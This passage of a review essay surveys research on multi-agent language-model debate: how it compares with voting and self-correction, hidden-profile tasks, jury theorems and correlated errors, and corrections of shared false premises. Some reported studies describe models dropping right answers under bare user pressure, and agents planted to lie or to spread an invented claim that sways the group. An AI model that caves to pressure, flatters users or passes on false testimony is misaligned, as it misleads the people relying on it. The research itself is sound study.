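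Choi and colleagues also checked whether average accuracy stays level from round to round, as the theorem predicts, and they describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen, that description fits four tests, where accuracy changed by about a point or less over five rounds, but accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points on arithmetic, school mathematics and formal logic. Single Qwen agents got 81% of the arithmetic right, but accuracy in the first listed round was 54%. This suggests that the listed rounds begin after the first exchange and that the largest drop happened before them.

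A more direct check supports the theorem better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of formal-logic discussions five times from the same starting point. In all six comparisons, average accuracy after that round was within 2.3 percentage points of accuracy before it. This doesn't show that belief is steady on each question, since gains on some could cancel losses on others.

If neutral updating is the problem, one remedy is to bias the updates towards the truth. In one version of the experiment, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion, which raised Qwen's average to about 83%. This method requires knowing the right answers in advance. A practical substitute is to let agents keep an answer if it matches the previous round's majority. This raised the average for two rounds of open discussion from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting once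 and stopping.

### Discussion against self-correction

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared their committees of ten with a self-correction control, in which each agent saw its own previous answer but nothing from its peers. In another control, they replaced the peers' contributions to the prompt with reasoning about unrelated problems, to show how much of the effect comes from having more text to read.

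The tests were GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and accounting:

| Test and model | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
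| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than discussion in every row, though the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while ten agents in discussion scored 60.7% using 17,401.

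Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard was 48.3% with self-correction, 31.3% with unrelated solutions and 20.7% with peers' answers. About three fifths of the drop therefore occurred even with unrelated solutions, and conformity can't explain that part. Unrelated solutions helped Qwen more than relevant ones did. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that a worked solution to another problem may still demonstrate useful arithmetic or formatting.

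They also measured how often agents abandoned right answers and repaired wrong ones during discussion, and how often a right answer got lost in the vote, meaning that at least one member gave it but the committee did not:

| Test and model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Questions with a right answer lost in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
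| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% |

In three rows, agents repaired wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones, yet their committees still did worse than with self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the vote wiped out the members' gains. There is a simpler explanation, at least for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The first rate is a share of right answers and the second a share of wrong ones. If a share a of the members is right, one round changes that share by

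(1 − a) × repair rate − a × abandonment rate

With Qwen's rates, this is zero when a is 59%. Single Qwen agents already got 57.3% right, so discussion had little room to help. After discussion, members got 59.9% right and their committees got 60.7%, so voting didn't erase the members' gain.

Right answers that an agent gave but the vote rejected are also weak evidence against discussion. On MMLU-Hard, more were lost after self-correction (21.0% for Qwen, 22.7% for Ministral and 41.7% for Llama) than after discussion. Isolated agents give more varied answers, so at least one is more likely to be right. But if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so one right answer doesn't show that any agent knew it.

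Agents also abandon right answers without peer influence. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in discussion, 6.2% when they worked alone and 7.1% when they read unrelated reasoning, so almost all of the losses in discussion would have happened without the group.

The results for Ministral on GSM-Hard are stronger evidence of a group effect. In 100 of 300 runs (100 problems, three times each), self-correction produced the right answer and discussion did not. In 56 of those 100, a majority of the discussing members had started with the right answer. So in nearly a fifth of all runs, a committee lost a correct majority on a problem that isolated agents solved. This is close to group-only revision, but the comparison is between whole committees, so it doesn't show that each member would have kept its answer alone. The longer prompt may also have caused some of the reversals.

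Technical details of an experiment can greatly affect how discussion compares with voting or self-correction. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each response to 350 tokens, Ministral's discussions on MMLU-Hard scored 40.7%, compared with 67.0% for self-correction. Most of the discussing agents had run out of tokens before stating a final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. Choi and colleagues found that the way software extracted agents' answers could change whether discussion or voting scored higher. On one mathematics test, discussion led voting by 75.3% to 67.0% with an older extraction method, but voting led by 94.0% to 88.7% once agents had to state their final answer in a fixed format.

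Discussion did beat self-correction in a few of Bertalanič and Fortuna's smaller experiments. A mixed committee of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after discussion and 50.0% after self-correction, but it did worse after discussion on MMLU-Hard (48.0% against 54.5%). With Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, discussion scored 90% on MMLU-Hard and self-correction 87%, while self-correction scored slightly higher on GSM-Hard. Each of these tests had only 100 questions, so Qwen3-8B's three-point gain on MMLU-Hard amounts to about three questions.

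### When discussion can beat a vote

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the martingale theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu, Tan and colleagues that discussion can outperform voting. That proof assumes that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. The other agents treat this answer as evidence and become more likely to be right. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether a right answer influences other agents more than a wrong one.

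Confidence is one way to supply the extra weight. Suppose the five agents with counts of (3, 2) add 1.2 for each right answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, because right answers tend to come with higher confidence. Their expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64 in one round. More generally, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that discussion improves beliefs on average if confidence tracks correctness.

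The stated confidence of ordinary models hardly tracks correctness. In the discussions Bertalanič and Fortuna ran on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98 out of 100 but got 14% of the answers right. Their confidence was only 1.9 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately and to take their peers' confidence into account. They also made the first answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five with as many different answers as possible. Together, the changes beat a vote in all 16 comparisons (two models on eight sets of questions), by 2.4 points on average. Training the models to combine answers without the reward for accurate confidence did less well in 15 of the 16, so the confidence itself seems to have helped. But the vote apparently came from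 untrained agents, so some of the gain may reflect better first answers.

Varied first answers are a less reliable remedy by themselves. They raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B committees that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%, yet the two models still scored below a vote in 5 of the 16 comparisons. Variety can also lower the share of right answers. If seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are all different, a selection of five that includes every distinct answer would contain two right answers and three wrong ones, cutting the right share from 70% to 40%. Variety helps only if the agents can recognise the right answer when they read it.

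Liu and colleagues tried to teach that skill directly. In their version of the counting model, an agent also adds counts based on its own critique of what it has read. If the five agents with counts of (3, 2) each add one such count, and that count goes to the right answer 80% of the time, their expected belief in the right answer rises by (0.8 − 0.6)/11, or about 0.02. Later rounds add less because each new count is a smaller share of the total. Members' answers also become more alike, which weakens the vote, so accuracy can peak after a few rounds and then decline.

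During training, the model received two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, typically with conflicting answers, and earned a reward for then answering correctly. Liu and colleagues tested committees of five on four sets of competition and other mathematics problems, comparing a vote among the members' first answers with the result after one round of discussion. Without the training, discussion changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B committees from 54.2% to 53.6%. With it, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. Better first answers can't explain this 4.9-point gain, because the 56.7% already reflects the trained model's first answers. The gain might still come from a second look at the problem, since the comparison didn't include agents that took the extra turn alone.

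Another option is to discuss only the questions that seem to need it. Yoa and colleagues had one agent answer first, then consult peers one at a time if it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. These probabilities were more informative than the stated confidence in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. The answer was right 85.5% of the time when its least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.5.

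With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, this selective method scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for an ordinary discussion among three agents. It solved only four more problems than the vote, but used about a fifth as many tokens. But with GPT-4.1-mini on a harder set of mathematics problems, ordinary discussion beat the vote by 86.4% to 84.7%, despite having fewer agents.

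### How groups of people compare

Agents reach agreement more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to re-create 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason selection task. In this task, participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people get it wrong at first. Each agent started with one real participant's answer from before the discussion, and all agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

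The human groups reached full agreement in 24% of cases if a silent member's last selection counts as a final answer, but in 57% if only members who posted a message count. About a fifth of the people never posted, while agents almost always did, so the fairest comparison is probably limited to the 45 groups in which every person posted a message. Of these, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of their re-creations in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second method of accounting for silent members gave almost identical gaps.

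The extra agreement did not mean the answers were accurate. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as *maple* and *lantern*, so that agents couldn't recall the well-known solution. In reasoning mode, nearly all groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12% with the original cards. The new words also made the rule less natural, so the puzzle may have been harder as well as less familiar.

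Shao then hid the peers' messages to see how much of the agreement came from discussion. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on reading one another's messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents had started with different people's answers, and most would have ended with the same one without discussion.

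## When is it right for a group to reach a conclusion that none of its members holds?

In most of the comparisons between discussion and voting, every agent had the same information, so the group knew no more than each member did. When members have different information, a group can be right to accept something that each member should reject given only its own information.

### Three clues or one

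Suppose a committee has to decide whether a hypothesis is true, and everyone starts by giving it a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. Then each of three members finds a different clue that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One clue doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 0.33, so each member alone should reject the hypothesis. If the clues are independent of one another, apart from their connection to the hypothesis, all three together raise the odds eightfold to 2, a probability of 0.67, so the committee should accept it.

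If all three members found the *same* clue, the odds double only once, so the committee should stay at 0.33. Moving to 0.67 would count one clue three times.

The members report 0.33 in both cases, so a committee that sees only their probabilities can't tell which case it is in. Averaging gives 0.33 either way, which is right for one shared clue and wrong for three separate ones. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, set out when probabilities are enough. If the clues are independent and the committee knows the starting odds o₀, it can multiply the members' odds and divide out the extra copies of o₀:

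group odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹

In the example, this is 0.5³ / 0.25² = 2, so the committee is right to accept the hypothesis even though each member, who hasn't seen the other clues, is right to reject it.

With other kinds of evidence, no formula for combining probabilities can work. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent gives a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so the agents can find out whether the connectors match only by sharing the types. In 60 more complicated cases of this kind, pooling the probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while passing the facts to a final model gave it in all 60.

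The version of the solo control that gives one member everything the committee knew can therefore also help show whether a revision that only the group made was justified.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a type of task, now called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone has favour a worse option, and members can identify the best option only by sharing facts that they alone hold. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups given hidden profiles talk much more about the facts they have in common than about the ones they don't, and find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

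*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test for language models made up of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that one town has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that another has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a school on a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents each know one of a similar pair of facts that rules out the tunnel. The right choice is the school, which can also be reached by a driveway.

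Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. These are the average accuracies of the members' answers:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best of the 15 models. On average, the models got 30.1% right after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

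The groups failed mainly at sharing the facts rather than using them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups got 3.7% right in ordinary discussion but 92.6% when every agent's first message had to contain all its information. Accuracy reached 80.0% under a milder procedure, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds, along with a reason the leading option might be wrong.

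Newer models still have this problem. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench discussions among groups of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents, and the groups voted for the right option 24.6% of the time. The same model was right 89.7% of the time when it had every fact. A search for matching text found private facts stated in full in only 1.7% of cases, though it will have missed paraphrases. A fresh copy of the model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes from the discussion.

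HiddenBench is a weak test of good judgment because the shared facts always mislead. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.3% when given only the private facts, about 21 points higher than when given all the facts. A group could therefore do well by ignoring the facts its members shared, which would be a bad policy elsewhere. Imel and colleagues also wrote 60 new decisions and varied who held the helpful, misleading and irrelevant facts. On these, giving priority to the rarest facts was no better on average than choosing facts at random.

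In the same experiment, models counted one clue several times. Each fact in the notes was listed with the names of the agents who had stated it. The researchers had given the shared facts to all four agents, so four names were no better evidence than one. When the shared facts were the misleading ones, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. The extra weight isn't always harmful, because removing the names lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10.6 points when the shared facts were the helpful ones.

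Splitting up information also lowers success on problems drawn from real documents. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified sets of facts in which every fact was necessary for the right decision and the whole set was sufficient. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the source documents.

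Members with nothing useful to add can also hurt a group's results. In one of Park and colleagues' tests on tax problems, some members had documents but none of the necessary facts. Deleting their messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%.

Steering the discussion can help a lot. Babu and colleagues used a controller program that chose who should speak next and whether to request a new fact, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer. With the controller's simplest rules, accuracy on HiddenBench averaged 83% over 12 models, compared with 26% when agents just took turns. Agents that had all the facts from the start averaged 70%, but they didn't discuss the problem, so the extra turns in steered discussion may explain some of its lead over them. The scores for steered discussion are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they cover only 45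 of the 65 tasks.

### One false witness

A member that accepts facts it can't check relies on whoever reports them. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object's movements and asked where it ended up. They used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with 120 stories for each model. One agent that had seen the last move served as the key witness, and the results count only the other four agents' votes.

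Before the agents shared anything, most answered that they didn't know, and no group had a majority for the right place. After they read one another's statements, 61.7% of groups had a correct majority, and three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5%. This is a clear case of a group properly reaching a conclusion that its members couldn't reach separately. But when the key witness lied, only 14.2% of groups ended with a correct majority, even though a second, honest witness had also seen the last move.

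In a version with GPT-5.5, the key witness left without testifying, and the remaining four agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories. When the witness gave false testimony before leaving, they did so in only 37. The loss of the witness's evidence can't explain this drop, because the group lacked that evidence in both cases. So the openness to new facts that lets a group solve a hidden profile also lets one false report mislead it.

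### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group can also be more reliable than its members without sharing any evidence. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who each have the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and who make their mistakes independently. With an odd number of them, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The earlier figure of 68% for five members who are each right with probability 0.6 is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four and five of them are right:

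10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, majority voting makes a group of independent members more accurate than each member if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. When each member is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 members is right about 98% of the time. When that probability is 0.4, a majority of five members is right only 32% of the time.

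A group can be right to reach a conclusion that none of its members holds if it votes on the premises instead of the conclusion. List and Pettit's three workers, for example, all reject the conclusion, although each of its three premises has a two-to-one majority. Suppose that each worker is right about each premise with probability r, that all these judgments are independent, and that each premise was as likely as not to be true beforehand. A premise with two votes for it and one against is then true with probability r, and all three premises are true with probability r³, which is above one half only if r is above about 0.79. The group should therefore accept the conclusion if its members are right about each premise 85% of the time (0.85³ = 0.61), but not if they are right 70% of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

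### Why copies of one model are a poor jury

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to make mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions.

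They represent each vote as depending on a hidden score,

score of member i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

where W is the same for all members on a given case, εᵢ is particular to member i, and both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The member makes a mistake if its score is above a cutoff. The number ρ is the correlation between members' scores, from 0 for independent members to 1 for members that always err together. Adding members averages out the individual parts but leaves W untouched, so even an unlimited majority is wrong with probability

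Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each member's chance of being right and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For repeated samples from one model, the median estimate of ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such samples reduced the average loss, a weighted sum of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by only 0.001. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With that value and p = 0.6, the formula gives an error of 37%, so a committee of any size would be right at most 63% of the time, which is less often than five independent members would be.

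These estimates leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes carry too little information to estimate ρ. Still, another vote from the same model seems to add little more than a repeat of the same clue. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

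### How honest discussion can overturn a correct majority

*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) proves a jury theorem for voters who talk to one another, unlike Condorcet's. In the model, ℓ of the m pieces of evidence support option a and the rest support b. Option a is the better one because ℓ is more than half of m. Each member draws k pieces at random and votes for whichever option has more support among them. In each round, members who disagree with the majority reveal all their evidence for their own side, and everyone takes it into account and votes again. This continues until everybody agrees or nobody has anything new to reveal.

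In their example, five pieces of evidence support a and four support b, and three members hold three pieces each. The first two members each have two pieces for a and one for b, so a wins by two votes to one. The third member dissents and reveals two pieces for b that the others haven't seen. The first two now each have two pieces for a and three for b, so they switch, and the group unanimously chooses b, the worse option. Discussion then stops because nobody disagrees, so nobody has a reason to reveal evidence for a. This is a group-only revision in which no member lied, conformed or misjudged the evidence it had.

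It might seem that larger groups would avoid this, but they can make it almost certain. Take 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for a and 40 for b, and a very large group. (The theorem assumes that k is odd, which rules out ties at the start.)

- **If each member draws 39 pieces or fewer**, the first vote is almost certainly for a, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. The dissenters between them hold all 40 pieces for b and reveal them. No member has 40 pieces for a, so everyone switches to b, and the discussion ends.
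- **If each draws between 41 and 63**, most members switch to b, but a few had enough evidence for a to hold out. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal all 60 pieces for a, and everyone switches back.
- **If each draws 69 or more**, most members have enough evidence for a to keep their answer throughout.

The first case is the worrying one, and Bauer and Haret suspect that it is the most realistic, because it covers members who have seen only a modest share of the evidence. The group fails because only dissenters reveal evidence. If everyone had to reveal everything, as in the most successful version of HiddenBench, a large group would see all the evidence, 60 pieces for a and 40 against, and choose a. But in the model, evidence is never false and members always accept it, and Yan and colleagues' experiment shows how much can go wrong when evidence can be false.

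### Is a peer's disagreement evidence?

In the cases so far, members had reason to change their minds because others knew something they didn't. Philosophers have mostly debated a harder case, in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at assessing it. They call such people epistemic peers. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each person owes $43 while the other calculates $45.

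According to conciliationism, both friends should become much less confident in their own answers, because each knows that one of them has made a mistake and has no independent reason to think it was the other. On Adam Elga's "equal weight" version, each should treat the two answers as equally likely to be right. According to steadfastness, a person can sometimes reasonably keep their view. Thomas Kelly has argued that what a person should believe depends on what the original evidence supports, so the friend who did the sum correctly needn't give up the answer just because the other made a mistake.

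Elga objects that standing firm makes self-flattery too easy. A friend who blamed the other for every such dispute could, after enough of them, conclude that they were better at arithmetic without checking any of the bills. A common objection to conciliationism is that it undermines itself. Able philosophers reject it, so its supporters should by their own standard lose confidence in it.

For a conciliationist, an agent that switches after seeing only its peers' answers may be responding sensibly to evidence that it has made a mistake, even though the switch looks like conformity. For a defender of steadfastness like Kelly, an agent can keep its answer if its original reasoning was sound, but this is hard to apply when the agent can't tell whether it was. The prompts that made Hussain and Nielbo's models less likely to switch did so for wrong answers as well as right ones.

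Conciliationism also does not always mean splitting the difference. The three members who each say 0.33 should all move to 0.67 if they know that their clues are different.

How far an agent should defer to its peers also depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and four peers all give the opposite answer. Each of the five is right 80% of the time. If all five make their mistakes independently, the odds that the agent is right are 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 to 64, and it should switch. But if the four peers are copies of one other model and always make the same mistakes, they count as a single peer. The odds are then 4 × 1/4, or even, and the agent has no more reason to adopt their answer than to keep its own.

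## What happens when members ask for sources or are shown a correction?

Once most members of a committee hold the same false answer, they may need outside information to correct it. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues recorded, agents that had privately moved to a false answer rarely moved back, and neither a larger group nor a more knowledgeable model prevented this. But models also change their answers when someone merely challenges them, so a change after a correction doesn't prove that the agents responded to evidence.

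### Challenges that contain no evidence

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured how often ten models gave way to pressure alone. Each model answered up to 600 multiple-choice questions by itself. After a right answer, a simulated user expressed doubt, claimed that an authority disagreed, or proposed a particular wrong option. After a wrong answer, the user proposed the right one. The user never gave a reason, so the evidence stayed the same throughout. These are the results for the explicit suggestions, for eight of the models:

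| Model | Right answers dropped after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed after a right suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.9% | 70.5% | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
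| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

Nee and colleagues call the difference between the two rates "selectivity". A high rate of correction means little by itself, since a model can achieve it by adopting every option the user proposes, as SmolLM3-3B did. The two rates correspond to Hussain and Nielbo's resistance and receptivity, with a user in place of the peers.

Some models gave up right answers more often under vague pressure than when the user suggested a specific wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini got 79.1% of the questions right at first, but only 29.8% both at first and after all three kinds of challenge: doubt, an appeal to authority, and an explicit wrong suggestion. It therefore abandoned about 62% of its right answers under at least one challenge. It abandoned only 3.9% after a wrong suggestion, so it must have abandoned at least 58% after doubt or an appeal to authority. Gemini 2.5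 Flash abandoned only 14% across all three challenges. Gemma3-4B dropped right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user cited an authority than when the user expressed doubt, though neither message contained an argument.

A peer's argument falls between a bare challenge and new evidence. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reflected alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the peers' reasoning. The peers had the same question and no extra sources. Their reasoning may have identified a real mistake or just been persuasive.

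Telling agents to "verify" doesn't necessarily give them anything new to check against. Under the main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent must verify its answer against its peers' answers and note the most important agreement or disagreement. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three GPT-5.5 agents, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judge whether a text supports a claim. In the second round they read one another's arguments but get no further evidence.

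### A correction after a shared false premise

In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested how groups respond to a correction. Five copies of one model discussed a false premise, such as the claim that eating only lemons cures all cancers, as if it were settled. After four turns, the program inserted an authoritative statement that the premise was wrong, and the discussion continued for up to six more turns. In each turn, the agents saw the same history but not one another's new replies.

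Arman ran each of the 31 premises ten times, giving 310 paired episodes for each condition and model. A group counted as recovered if, in some turn after the correction, its replies contained at least two keywords from the correct account and a separate model judged that the group had accepted the correction.

In some conditions, the program also inserted a dissent prompt, which said that the agents were agreeing too quickly and that each had to find a different flaw, blind spot or counterexample in the consensus. The prompt contained no facts about the premise. In another condition, the agents had five fixed personas, such as a sceptic and a defender of the mainstream view.

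| Condition | GPT-4o-mini groups that recovered | Gemini 2.5 Flash groups that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Fixed personas | 35.8% | not run |
| Dissent prompt at random, less often | 52.9% | not run |
| Dissent prompt at random, more often | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent prompt when replies became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |

Most groups of either model failed to recover when given only the correction. The dissent prompt helped GPT-4o-mini groups but had no effect on Gemini groups, a difference far too large to be chance. Timing the prompt to moments of close agreement may not matter, because its 4.2-point advantage over random timing wasn't statistically significant.

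### Telling revision from rewording

An agent can follow an instruction to disagree and still accept the premise. In the lemon discussions, Gemini agents disagreed about whether lemons work through acidity, alkalinity or the body's recycling of its own cells, but they all concluded that lemons cure cancer. A measure that only counted differences between the replies would have shown a lot of disagreement.

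Arman therefore measured the variety of the replies and the group's position separately. For variety, a program turned each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

coherence = 1 / (average squared distance of the replies from their mean + a small constant)

A lower value means more varied replies. For position, a model rated each turn from −3, where the group strongly endorses the premise, to +3, where it strongly rejects it. The instructions stated that five agents who defend the premise through five different mechanisms still score −3. A model also sorted individual replies after the dissent prompt into three types:

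| Reply after the dissent prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes that the premise is wrong | 49% | 2% |
| Rewords the premise but keeps it | 24% | 94% |
| Changes the subject or hedges | 27% | 4% |

These percentages come from only 160 replies. Arman checked the position ratings against one human reader, who agreed with the main judge on 81% of 52 turns. A second judge from the Gemini family was even stricter with the Gemini groups, so bias towards GPT's own replies is unlikely to explain the gap.

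More varied replies were a very poor sign of revision. After the dissent prompt, replies from both models became more varied, with coherence falling by 2.16 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.26 for Gemini, but only the GPT-4o-mini groups recovered more often. Some of the fall in coherence may have happened anyway, because the program inserted the prompt when coherence was unusually high. Across all turns after the correction, the correlation between coherence and position ranged from −0.23 to +0.13, depending on the model and condition, so variety accounted for at most about 5% of the differences in position.

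Arman also recorded when groups recovered, in one episode per premise. With or without the dissent prompt, 15 of the 31 GPT-4o-mini groups recovered in the first turn after the correction. Of the other 16, one recovered later without the prompt and six with it. No Gemini group recovered later than the first turn. Without the dissent prompt, groups that didn't accept the correction immediately rarely accepted it later.

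Some of these recoveries may have been brief. When Arman required the judge to accept two turns in a row, the dissent prompt's advantage for GPT-4o-mini in these episodes shrank from five recoveries (21 against 16) to one (13 against 12). The numbers are small, but the prompt may have produced only momentary concessions rather than lasting revisions.

*Wavering Oracles* found that GPT-4o-mini, tested alone, drops many right answers when a user merely expresses doubt or cites an authority, while Gemini 2.5 Flash drops few. A prompt that requires criticism might therefore make GPT-4o-mini abandon whatever the group has been saying, true or false. Arman used only false premises, so the experiment can't distinguish this from sensitivity to the correction. Episodes in which the group starts from a true premise and receives a false "correction" would help separate the two.

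### The missing lone agent

Arman did not run the same procedure with a lone agent, and describes the aim as testing groups rather than whether an isolated model can spot a false claim. The experiment therefore shows that groups often fail to revise, but not that being in a group causes the failure. A lone model might be just as unlikely to revise a premise after writing four replies in support of it.

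A solo control would have one agent develop the premise for four turns, read the same correction, and continue for as many turns as the group. If lone agents recovered more often than groups, the group would be preventing revisions that its members would make alone. If they recovered less often, groups would be making revisions that their members would not make alone.

The premise also came from the prompt, not the agents. A model may treat the discussion as an exercise in making things up, even if it would deny that lemons cure cancer in answer to a direct question. Arman similarly suggests that Gemini might take a request for flaws as intellectual play.

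### How the correction reaches the group

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents search a small simulated web. Each group had five honest agents and one that promoted an invented claim. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched, read the top three results along with their neighbours' messages and their own notes, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. The agent that promoted the claim published articles on this web, as did honest agents that came to accept it.

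When Yu and colleagues asked models about the claims directly, the models accepted 0% to 9.1% of them. In the groups, 33.7% to 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claim by the end, depending on the model and who could talk to whom. The average acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and from 0.6% to 39.9% for Claude Opus 5.

The direct question isn't a matched solo control for this apparently large group effect, because it came without search results. A lone agent that searched would have found the false articles too. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, so the group's own articles were not essential to the result. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining effect came from the neighbours' messages and how much from the search.

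Removing the source of the claim after five rounds changed acceptance by less than one percentage point. Corrections worked better, but how much better depended on how the agents received them:

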